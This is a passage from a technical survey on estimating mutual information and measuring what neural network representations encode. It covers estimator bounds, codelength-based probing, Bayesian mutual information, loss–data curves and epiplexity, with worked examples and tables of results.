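Training can also leave the estimate too low. Chan and colleagues found that MINE learned so slowly on a simple mixture of two-dimensional normal distributions that a researcher might stop too early and accept a large underestimate. Their version, which converged faster, compares the data with uniformly distributed points instead of shuffled pairs and computes the mutual information from the entropies of R and Y and their joint entropy. But they warn that neither method's output is a true bound, because overfitting can push it up and insufficient training can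 push it down. A validation set can reveal overfitting, but insufficient training is hard to detect without knowing the true value.

### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

McAllester and Stratos went on to prove that no cleverer formula can avoid the problem. Take any rule that turns N samples of (R,Y) into a number. Suppose that for every possible distribution, the number is at most the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then, if N is at least 50, the number is at most

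2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%, whatever distribution the samples come from. With 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits, and with a million it is 47 bits. A guaranteed bound of 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

The proof uses the fact that the mutual information of discrete variables is at most the entropy of either one. A guaranteed lower bound on the information is therefore also one on each entropy, and the birthday problem makes entropy hard to bound from below. Among N draws from M equally likely values, about N²/2M pairs match. If M is much larger than N², the draws will almost certainly all be different, just as they would if M were a billion times larger. Someone who sees N different values can't rule out an M as small as a few dozen times N², for which the entropy is 2 ln N plus a small constant.

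For an arbitrary distribution, McAllester and Stratos construct a decoy with low entropy:

1. Keep the kN² most probable values and their probabilities.
2. Spread the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values.

The decoy has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most 2 ln N + ln 2k. In both distributions, each value outside the first kN² has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), so a sample of N rarely contains any of them twice. The pattern of repeated values then looks the same under both, and a rule that is safe for the decoy must give an equally low number for the original. With k = 34, the probabilities work out to the theorem's 96%, and ln 2k is 4.2, below the theorem's constant of 5. Estimation is no easier for continuous variables, because their mutual information is the highest value that any division into bins can give.

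The theorem limits what an estimator can guarantee, so an estimate above the limit can still be correct. McAllester and Stratos also explain why nobody should expect such guarantees for text. Guaranteeing a lower bound on the entropy of text would require proving that no future model, however intelligent, could predict the text better than the bound allows.

### The difference of two cross-entropies

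Upper bounds on entropy are much easier. The cross-entropy of any model is an upper bound, and if its loss on a single example has a maximum, F, then with probability 1 − δ the average loss on N test examples is within

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the expected loss, however large the entropy is. McAllester and Stratos therefore propose training two models, one that predicts Y alone and one that predicts Y from R, and subtracting their cross-entropies:

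Î(R;Y) = min E[−ln q(Y)] − min E[−ln q(Y|R)]

This is a probing estimate in which a trained model also supplies H(Y). They tested it on pairs of 128-dimensional normal vectors with a known amount of mutual information, using batches of 128. These were the results, in nats:

| True information | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
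| 18.41 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stopped at its upper limit, ln 128 = 4.85. The difference of entropies was by far the most accurate, and it did almost as well when the models used a logistic distribution instead of the correct normal one. But the test was easier than working with real data. Every training step used fresh data, so there was little opportunity to overfit, and each method used the settings that brought its final estimate closest to the true value, which is unknown with real data. The test's smooth, bell-shaped distributions also suit the difference of entropies particularly well.

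On real text, the method estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, it came close, with −2.4 and −2.6 bits. However, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both of its terms contain modelling error. The two models can also be inconsistent, because averaging q(y|r) over all representations need not give q(y). The 120-bit estimate is therefore plausible, but its error is unknown.

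### Short labels and whole texts

The theorem rarely matters for an ordinary probing label. A part-of-speech label with 17 values has an entropy of at most ln 17 = 2.83 nats, and its mutual information with the representation cannot exceed that entropy. The theorem's limit is 12.8 nats with only 50 samples. InfoNCE's ceiling is also too high to matter here with a batch of 1,024. The accuracy of an estimate for such a label depends on how well the probe fits, which the approximation and estimation gaps describe.

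The limit matters when the property is a whole text, such as when a researcher asks how much of a prompt someone could reconstruct from a vector. The news experiment's training data had 68,348 pairs of articles, for which the theorem's limit is about 39 bits. No method could have guaranteed 120 bits from that many pairs without assumptions about how people write.

Researchers who create the data themselves avoid this obstacle, because they know H(Y) exactly and need only an upper bound on H(Y|R). The theorem applies to rules that must work for every distribution, and the design of the data excludes nearly all distributions. Suppose each prompt contains a random 100-digit number, which has an entropy of 100 log₂ 10 = 332 bits. A probe predicts the digits one at a time and never gives any digit a probability below 0.001, so its total loss is at most 997 bits. If the average loss on 10,000 test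 prompts is 32 bits, the formula above gives a margin of 13.5 bits at 95% confidence. The vectors then contain at least 287 bits about the number, which is over eight times the theorem's limit for 10,000 samples.

Huang and colleagues' images of coloured shapes had this advantage because every scene was equally likely. However, the result applies to artificial data, and a model may represent random digits quite differently from ordinary prose.

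### Counting after compression

Another approach compresses each vector into one of a small number of codes and counts how often each code occurs with each label. This is simple and needs no probe, but plug-in entropies have the downward bias described in the previous section. For example, if we toss a fair coin twice, the tosses agree half the time, giving a plug-in entropy of 0 bits, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

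The same holds for conditional entropy because, as Wu and Farnia note, it is a concave function of the joint distribution. This means that a mixture of distributions has a conditional entropy at least as high as the average of theirs. Averaged over repeated samples, the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality the average plug-in estimate is at most the true value.

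A plug-in entropy estimate also can't exceed log N, the value it takes when all N observations are different. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent random bits. The true entropy rises linearly with the number of bits, reaching 20 bits if each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The estimates began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight bits and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or just under 10. By their rule, 800 samples are enough for about 2⁷ possible values and 10,000 samples for about 2¹⁰. A test set of 10,000 images is therefore just large enough for a layer of ten binary neurons, but several earlier studies had counted the states of wider layers.

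For mutual information between two codes, chance works in the opposite direction. If the codes have K₁ and K₂ possible values, the plug-in estimate is too high by about

(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / 2N nats

because some combinations occur together by luck. With 256 and 64 values and 100,000 samples, the excess is 0.08 nats. An appendix to *Internal Planning in Language Models* gives this formula with a minus sign, which is a slip.

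### Planning measured with codes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* used counting to study how far ahead a language model's computation looks. It compressed activations with a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder). An encoder turns a block of activations into a short vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that entry alone. The entry's number is the code. The steps were as follows:

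1. Run the model on a prompt and compress the activations at every position and every layer except the last into one of 256 codes.
2. Let the model continue the text, and compress its final-layer vector at each new position into one of 64 codes.
3. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together, and compute the mutual information.
4. Divide by the largest value in the experiment, since only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful.

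In sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's code shared with later positions fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second task, finding a path through a graph from a fixed start to a fixed goal, the information stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. One explanation is that the model works backwards from the goal.

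Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. When the model found one correct path, the prompt's code had 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about a decoy for short paths, and 1.45 times as much for long ones. These figures are for models trained in the usual way to predict the next token. Those models solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones.

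The study used codes instead of probes because a probe's loss also depends on the complexity and units of its target, as the constant-label example showed for complexity. Two-layer probes trained on the grammar task predicted tokens clearly better than chance only for the next position. Their errors in predicting later activation vectors were about the same at every distance, so the probes gave no useful information about planning.

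The criticism of probe losses applies to raw losses and accuracies. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) largely resolves the problem for labels, and learning the width of the predicted distribution resolves it for units. Predicting an entire activation vector remains difficult, so the study has good reason to seek an alternative to a probe in that case.

However, the compression loses much of the information in the activations. On short paths, it reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, or at most 8 bits. The decoder's reconstruction error was on average 75% as long as the original activation vector, and 48% for the final-layer vectors, which used 64 codes. By the data-processing inequality, the true mutual information between codes can't exceed that between the activations. It also can't exceed 6 bits, the most that 64 codes can carry.

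Compression also affects the result more than the study's comparison with probes suggests. The activations for a prompt almost certainly determine the prompt, and the prompt determines both correct paths and the decoys. Without compression, the activations would therefore have complete information about all of them, and the contrast between correct paths and decoys would disappear. The ratio of 7.6 reflects which features the VQ-VAE kept. Since the VQ-VAE keeps whatever best reconstructs the activations, the result is still decent evidence that correct paths account for more of the model's activity than decoys do. But the choice of compressor plays much the same role as the choice of predictive family in V-information and needs a similar justification.

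The study tested its codes on data with known mutual information. It gave each of 1,024 symbols its own block of real activations and varied how often a second symbol matched the first. At every codebook size, the mutual information between codes rose and fell with the true value, and it came closer to that value as the codebook grew. The estimates stayed in the correct order even when each symbol had 16 unrelated blocks of activations. This supports using the codes for comparisons, though a real model's activations aren't divided into 1,024 distinct categories.

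Sorting the activations of a large language model into bins takes too much memory, so Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use a softer form of compression. They scale each vector to length 1, compare it with a set of random directions, and give it a share in each direction according to the angle between them. Averaging the shares over many tokens gives a distribution whose entropy is easy to compute. Subtracting the average entropy within each label gives the mutual information between the label and a direction drawn at random according to the shares. With plenty of data, this can't exceed the information in the vector itself, for the same reason as before. The method discards the length of every vector, and the result depends on how sharply the shares are concentrated on the nearest direction. It also needs many examples of each label. When the labels were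 sequences of preceding tokens, estimates were robust for up to three tokens, but the data became sparse at four.

### What recent benchmarks found

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* compares critics with two other kinds of estimator. Nearest-neighbour methods, such as the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger (KSG) estimator, estimate the local density of the data from the distance between each point and its neighbours. They need no training, but the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

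Diffusion-based methods such as MINDE gradually add random noise to one variable, say R. A network learns the score of the noisy vector R_t, which is the gradient of its log density and points towards more probable vectors. It learns this once with knowledge of Y and once without. The more Y reveals about R, the more the two scores differ:

I(R;Y) ≈ ½ ∫ E‖s(R_t|Y) − s(R_t)‖² dt

The integral runs over the noising process, with noise added at a constant rate.

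Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, found that no estimator was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods beat critics on low-dimensional data with a fraction of the computation. Diffusion methods did best when the variables had many dimensions and shared a lot of information. For two 64-dimensional normal vectors sharing 128 nats, the diffusion method MINDE recovered about 100, far more than critics can. But when the benchmark converted each component to a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, MINDE recovered only about 50. Diffusion methods also needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

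Foresti and colleagues controlled the true information in their image tests by pairing images related only by class or brightness. The table shows errors in nats at the highest amount of information in each test. A dash means the method ran out of time or became numerically unstable.

| Data | True information | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, same class | 2.3 | – | 0.40 | 1.36 | – | 0.51 |
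| Handwritten digits, related brightness | 5.0 | – | 2.30 | 3.49 | – | 0.93 |
| Photographs as 16-number embeddings, same class | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Photographs as 512-number embeddings, same class | 2.3 | – | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

The critics received the digits as raw pixels and the photographs as embeddings computed by a network. When given the raw photographs instead, they failed completely. A critic could in principle learn to compress the photographs itself, but compressing them beforehand helped greatly. Neural networks' activations are already processed in this way, so the embedding results are probably the better guide for probing. However, the task was easy, because the critics only had to detect which of ten classes a pair shared.

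In experiments by Abdelaleem and colleagues, whether high-dimensional estimation was possible depended on the number of hidden variables relating the two vectors, rather than on the vectors' length. If ten hidden variables contribute equally to a total of 4 bits, each contributes 0.4 bits, equivalent to a correlation of 0.65. With 500 hidden variables and the same total, as in the test where the estimates stayed far too low, each contributes only 0.008 bits, a correlation of about 0.11. Their analysis suggests that, for a given amount of information, the required sample size grows with the square of the number of hidden variables.

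When the true mutual information was 8 bits, the methods gave different estimates even with ten hidden variables. InfoNCE reached its upper limit. SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the critic's scores to reduce variance, overestimated the information more as the sample grew, because larger samples allowed longer training. A variant that adds noise to the critic's embeddings and penalises overly specific ones stayed close to 8 bits with about 100 or more samples.

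More data doesn't solve every problem in estimating high mutual information. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which changes extremely fast as ρ approaches 1. Foresti and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats, and that an error of one millionth in ρ, roughly the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, is enough to spoil the estimate there. Diffusion-based estimators have a related weakness, because the network never receives data without noise. When two variables are almost identical, even the smallest amount of noise destroys much of their shared information.

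When both variables are vectors, Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend starting with InfoNCE, which is stable, and checking whether the estimate is close to the log of the batch size. If it is, the true mutual information is probably higher, and they suggest increasing the batch size and switching to SMILE or its regularised variant. If InfoNCE and SMILE disagree substantially, they recommend the regularised variant.

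## Counting the cost of learning the probe

V-information depends on the best predictor in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that predictor. Suppose one layer of a model stores two fair bits in a vector of two components, and another layer stores the same two bits among 4,094 components of noise. The property to predict is their exclusive-or. A small network can compute it from either vector, so the V-information is 1 bit in both cases. But a probe trained on the longer vector has to find which two components matter, and with a few hundred examples it may learn nothing.

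This difficulty appears in the estimation gap, which is an error when estimating the V-entropy. Several other measures include the gap in the result, on the grounds that a property is easier to extract if a probe can learn it from fewer examples.

### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a communication problem. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have a probe q, Alice can encode each label in −log₂ q(y|r) bits, so the length of the message is the probe's total log loss, to within one bit.

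But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also has to convey it somehow. Sending the weights as plain numbers would make the message far too long. A linear probe on a 4,096-component vector has 4,097 weights, which would take 131,104 bits at 32 bits each. Alice could send 1,000 binary labels without a probe in 1,000 bits.

The variational code sends the weights only as precisely as the labels require. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights θ. Training then finds a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the others, by minimising

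KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ q_θ(yᵢ|rᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β. Suppose the prior for one weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is normal with mean 0.5. If β has a standard deviation of 0.1, encoding the weight takes 2.8 bits, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 it takes 0.6. If β equals the prior, the weight takes no bits. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours sparse networks, so training also removed neurons that the probe didn't need.

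The online code never sends the weights. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights, the training procedure and a division of the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice encodes the next block with that probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his identical copy.
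5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

For example, Alice might send 1,000 binary labels in four blocks:

| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has trained on | Loss per label (bits) | Cost of the block (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.5 | 300 |

The total is 600 bits, compared with 1,000 for the uniform code. After the last block, both can train a final probe on all 1,000 labels. If its loss is 0.45 bits per label, anyone who had this probe from the start could have sent the labels in 450 bits. The other 150 bits are needed because the probe has to be learned from the labels as they are sent.

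The online code needs only an ordinary probe and a loop. Like a test loss, it scores each label before the probe trains on it, so memorising labels doesn't shorten the code. The codelength depends on the blocks, because with larger blocks Alice uses each probe for longer before replacing it with a better one. Codelengths are therefore comparable only if the blocks are the same. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model of time series, updates a single probe batch by batch, mixing in older examples, instead of retraining.

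### Is the cost of learning the size of the probe?

The final loss of 0.45 bits could be measured on the training labels or on new ones, and the choice can greatly change the answer. Voita and Titov subtract the loss on the labels that Alice sent and call the remainder the cost of the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the held-out loss instead. They designed their measure, excess description length, to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one, but the definition also applies to a probe.

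Suppose the 1,000 labels are fair coin tosses. Sending them takes at least 1,000 bits on average. If the final probe has memorised them all, its training loss is close to zero, and the first method attributes 1,000 bits or more to learning the probe. But the probe has learned nothing that helps it predict new labels. Donoway and colleagues show that the excess description length for such labels is zero on average. Their argument assumes that memorising leaves the held-out loss at 1 bit. An overconfident probe can have a higher loss, which can make the measure negative.

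The name "cost of the model" also rests on a loose argument. Bob ends up with both the labels and the trained probe, so a description of the probe must be somewhere in the message. Yet every bit of the message encodes a label. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, worked out when the argument holds. They consider how the trained weights vary as the labels vary and the inputs stay fixed, and define the description length of the weights by that distribution. On average, the online codelength minus the final training loss is at least this description length if the following condition holds:

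q_θ(labels | inputs) ≥ T(labels | inputs, θ)

The left side is the probability that the trained network assigns to its training labels. The right side is the probability of those labels given that training on them produced the weights θ. The condition is plausible for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, if many sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails when the network underfits, or when the weights nearly determine the labels.

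A probe can easily violate this condition. In the example, suppose the labels have 0.45 bits of uncertainty each given the representations, the final training loss is 0.40 bits, and different sets of labels always lead to different weights. The weights then identify the labels, so by this definition their description length is at least 450 bits on average, but the online codelength minus the training loss is only 200 bits. Reading the difference as a cost of learning is therefore safer than reading it as the size of the probe.

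Yang and colleagues also found that the difference correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss across 540 image classifiers. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because their measure equals the excess description length plus the number of examples times that gap.

### Real tags and random tags

To test codelength as a measure, Voita and Titov compared part-of-speech tagging with a control task that assigns each word type one random tag, which stays the same in every context. They used representations from three layers of ELMo, where layer 0 is the context-independent input layer. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and was trained on about 950,000 words. The table gives codelengths in thousands of bits.

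| ELMo layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but their codes were over 60% longer. The two codes also gave the same order of layers, though one counts the weights and the other counts the examples needed to learn them. At layer 1, the online code for the real tags took about 0.1 bits per word, 1/53 the length of a uniform code over the 45 tags.

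The pruned probes help explain the difference. At layer 1, training with the variational code left 55 and 35 neurons in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

Random tags would need a long code with any probe, because each word type's tag is drawn independently and the message has to include every one. Real tags follow patterns that many words share, which shortens the code. The difference in codelength therefore reflects the labels as much as ELMo, and some of it would appear with any representation that identifies the words. It does show that codelength detects memorisation that accuracy misses.

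Codelength's practical advantage is its stability. Voita and Titov tried ten probe architectures on layer 0. Eight of them had higher accuracy on the random tags than on the real ones, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. Which of layers 1 and 2 had higher accuracy also depended on the random seed, while their codelengths stayed well apart. Their accuracies were 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another.

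Part of this stability comes from adding up losses over the whole course of learning, which averages out chance variation between training runs. But the sum also combines the remaining uncertainty with the bits needed to learn the probe, and a researcher may want to measure these separately. A codelength of 600 bits could consist of 450 bits of remaining uncertainty and 150 bits for learning the probe, or the reverse.

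### Bayesian mutual information

Another approach keeps the result in the familiar form of mutual information but makes the amount of data explicit. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, imagine an agent that starts with a prior over the parameters of its probe and updates it on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. The agent then has two predictions for the label, p_θ(y|d_N) without the representation and p_θ(y|r,d_N) with it. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between their expected losses:

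I_θ(R→Y|d_N) = E[−log p_θ(Y|d_N)] − E[−log p_θ(Y|R,d_N)]

Both averages use the true distribution of R and Y, not the agent's beliefs about it. An agent that is confidently wrong therefore scores poorly, even if it believes it has learned a lot.

Before any data, the value depends on the prior. Pimentel and Cotterell chose one for which the two initial predictions are the same, so the measure starts at zero. Other priors can make it negative. In an example of theirs, R and Y are independent and uniform over the same values, but the agent expects them to match. With two values, its prior gives a match a probability of 2/3. Its expected loss given R is

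−½ log₂ (2/3) − ½ log₂ (1/3) = 1.085 bits

The agent's cross-entropy is 1 bit without R and 1.085 bits with it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. Averaging over the agent's own beliefs would have given a gain of 0.082 bits, even though R contains no information.

As N grows, the measure converges to V-information under standard regularity conditions, where V is the set of predictors the prior allows. If V includes the true distribution, the agent is well specified and the limit is the mutual information. The limit is then the same for every representation that keeps inputs distinct, but the measure can approach it faster for some representations than for others. Pimentel and Cotterell, who had called for a definition of ease of extraction in the earlier paper they co-wrote, propose this measure as one.

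They trained probes to predict parts of speech and the grammatical relation between two words in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank (a collection of grammatically annotated sentences). They compared fastText and random word vectors with BERT and two of its 2019 successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

With little data, the high-dimensional vectors from BERT and its successors gave negative values on grammatical relations in English, meaning that an agent that ignored them and used only the label counts would have predicted better. FastText vectors gave positive values at the same dataset sizes. With plenty of English data, ALBERT did best. In English, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText on parts of speech as the data grew. The theory predicts this because both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the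 same mutual information with its tag.

The negative values are partly a product of the set-up. Exact Bayesian updating of a neural network is intractable, so the study used ordinary training with weight decay, which finds a single most probable set of weights instead of averaging over many. The prior on each weight was also very wide, with a standard deviation of 10. The result shows that a standard probe overfits large vectors when data is scarce. An agent with a narrower prior, or one that averaged over its uncertainty, would make less confident predictions after ten examples, and its values might stay close to zero.

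### The loss–data curve

Codelength and Bayesian mutual information both describe the same curve. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot L(n), the expected held-out loss of a probe trained on n examples, against n. They then locate the existing measures on this loss–data curve:

- The usual held-out loss of a probe is the height of the curve at one value of n.
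- The conditional entropy is the height that the curve approaches as n goes to infinity, if the probe is flexible enough. With a limited family of probes, the curve can fall no lower than the V-entropy.
- The online codelength is the area under the curve from zero to n.

Bayesian mutual information at N examples fits the same picture, as the distance from the curve up to the loss without the representation.

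Two curves can cross, and the choice of n then determines which representation looks better. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a label that is the parity of some of the bits in a long string (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise). One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the string itself. A probe can use the noisy copy immediately but can never predict the label perfectly from it. The string doesn't help until the probe has seen about as many examples as the string has bits, when it can solve a system of equations to find which bits matter.

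Let the string have 1,000 bits, and let the noisy copy be right 90% of the time, so that its loss is 0.469 bits. Suppose the probe knows this reliability from the start. The approximate results in bits are:

| Measure | Noisy copy | String |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after 500 examples | 0.469 | 1 |
| Loss after 1,500 examples | 0.469 | 0 |
| Codelength of 1,500 labels | 704 | 1,000 |
| Codelength of 5,000 labels | 2,345 | 1,000 |

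With 1,500 examples, the string has the lower loss, but the noisy copy still has the shorter codelength because the string's codelength includes the 1,000 bits accumulated before the probe found the rule. The string's codelength doesn't become shorter until about 2,130 examples.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a loss instead of a dataset size. The user chooses a threshold ε, and a probe counts as having solved the task when its expected loss is at most ε. The first of their measures, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of examples that achieves this:

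εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

The second, surplus description length, is the area between the curve and the threshold:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

The sum runs from i = 1 to infinity, but its terms are zero once the curve stays below ε. In the four-block example, with the block losses as the curve, a threshold of 0.45 bits gives a surplus of 55 + 35 + 30 + 30 = 150 bits, which equals the cost of learning above. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the surplus is 100 bits and 400 examples are enough.

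Neither measure depends on how much data the researcher has, as long as there is enough to reach the threshold. If there isn't, the result is a lower bound, a sign that it is too early to rank the representations. Whitney and colleagues repeated the ELMo experiment with real tags and a threshold of 0.1 nats. All losses and lengths in the table are in nats.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
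|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 461 examples | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Codelength of 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss after 474,838 examples | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Codelength of 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| ε sample complexity | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

The input layer had the shortest codelength with 461 labels but the longest with all the data. Layers 1 and 2 differ much more clearly in surplus than in final loss, since layer 2 needed over two and a half times as many nats as layer 1 to reach the same quality.

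### Choosing the threshold

The choice of ε replaces the choice of n and can reverse a ranking just as easily. In the parity example, with a threshold of 0.1 bits, the surplus is about 900 bits for the string and infinite for the noisy copy. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, it is about 500 bits for the string and zero for the noisy copy.

Near the bottom of the curve, a small change in the threshold has a large effect on the number of examples needed. The excess loss of an ordinary probe with k parameters is about k/(2n) nats once n is large, so reaching a threshold δ nats above the V-entropy takes about k/(2δ) examples. The 4,097-parameter linear probe needs about 102,000 examples to get within 0.02 nats of the V-entropy and about 205,000 to get within 0.01.

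Whitney and colleagues describe the surplus as bounded when the threshold equals the limit itself. Pimentel and Cotterell argue that it grows to infinity for a probe with continuous parameters, and the same formula shows that they are right for ordinary probes. Adding up k/2i for all i up to n gives about (k/2) ln n, which has no upper limit. The surplus stays finite if the threshold is strictly above the limit.

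For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the original inputs and using its validation loss as the threshold ε. For a practical system, the threshold should come from the quality the system needs. The second choice is easier to defend because the threshold has a meaning outside the measurement. When neither applies, researchers can plot the whole loss–data curve, which covers every threshold and takes no more computation.

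All these measures still depend on the training procedure. The string in the parity example becomes useful after 1,000 examples only if the probe solves the equations exactly, as Gaussian elimination does. A neural network trained by gradient descent might need far more examples. Whitney and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to specify a standard probing algorithm along with the task and the threshold.

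### Epiplexity

Epiplexity also separates what an observer has to learn from what remains unpredictable, but it limits the observer's computing time instead of the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* considers every program P that can compute the probability of a dataset X within a time limit T. The best program, P*, has the lowest total of its own length and the expected length of the data encoded with it:

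P* = argmin { |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)] }

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P* in bits. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term, the expected codelength of the data under P*. A repeated pattern has little of either. Random bits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a very short one that gives every string the same probability. The same is true of the outputs of a secure pseudorandom generator if the observer has only polynomial time.

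The paper demonstrates the difference with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Transformers were trained to predict a row's state after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they learned the task quickly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 their loss didn't improve, which indicates high entropy and hardly any epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating program doesn't explain why the results differ.

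These measurements of data are meant to help people choose training data, since the structure a model learns from one dataset may be useful for other tasks. In a comparison at equal computing budgets, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games had less, and small images had the least, with over 99% of the images' information counted as random.

Searching over all programs is impossible, so *From Entropy to Epiplexity* estimates epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler method uses the area below the training curve and above the final loss, which is the number of extra bits the online code uses while the probe is learning. In the four-block example, this method would give an epiplexity of about 150 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 450, if no other probe within the time limit had a lower total. The paper describes the method as heuristic, because it subtracts one upper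 bound from another.

A more rigorous method, requential coding, builds an explicit code for the trained network. A teacher network generates artificial training data for a student, and the code specifies each artificial example using roughly KL(teacher ‖ student) bits. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training exactly. Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than the simpler method. The simpler method's estimates were usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order.

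The paper also defines a conditional version for labels given inputs. To apply it to probing, a researcher would use R as the input and Y as the label. S_T(Y|R) would then be the length of the best time-limited program for reading the property from the representation, and H_T(Y|R) the uncertainty that remains. Nothing in the definition prevents this, but it would require several steps that ordinary probing doesn't:

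- setting a time limit that covers both training the probe and applying it;
- searching over probe sizes, amounts of training data and training settings for the lowest total codelength within that limit;
- encoding the chosen probe explicitly, if the result is to be more than a heuristic;
- keeping the number of labels fixed, because epiplexity usually grows with the dataset.

The two numbers would also have to be reported together. A low S_T(Y|R) could mean that the representation encodes the property simply, or that it contains nothing about the property that a program could learn in the time allowed. Only the entropy distinguishes these cases. High epiplexity is desirable in training data, but in a probe it would mean that the property is hard to extract.

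*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) applies epiplexity to representations, using a fast approximation to S_T(R|X), the conditional epiplexity of a representation given the input. A fixed random network turns each image into features, and a linear regression predicts the representation from them. The score is higher when the regression's weights are large and spread evenly over many directions. This differs from measuring how a representation encodes a property Y, because Y is not used in the calculation. The paper proves that two representations can have identical scores even though one allows perfect linear classification and the other allows accuracy no better than guessing.

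Their experiments, with small models trained briefly on ImageNet, agree with this. A fixed observer network could predict representations from one training objective better than those from another, removing 84% of the prediction error instead of 19%. Yet a linear probe on the more predictable representations classified only 3.3% of images correctly, compared with 7.0% for the others.

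## Choosing what to compare against

Pimentel and colleagues found 3.38 bits of information about English parts of speech in multilingual BERT's vectors, but this doesn't show that BERT had analysed any grammar. They also trained probes on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, and got 3.22 bits. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a vector that only identifies the word provides most of the information about its tag.

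To learn what the model contributed, a researcher has to compare the measurement with a simpler baseline. Comparisons with different baselines measure different things and sometimes rank the same two layers in opposite orders.

### Random labels and selectivity

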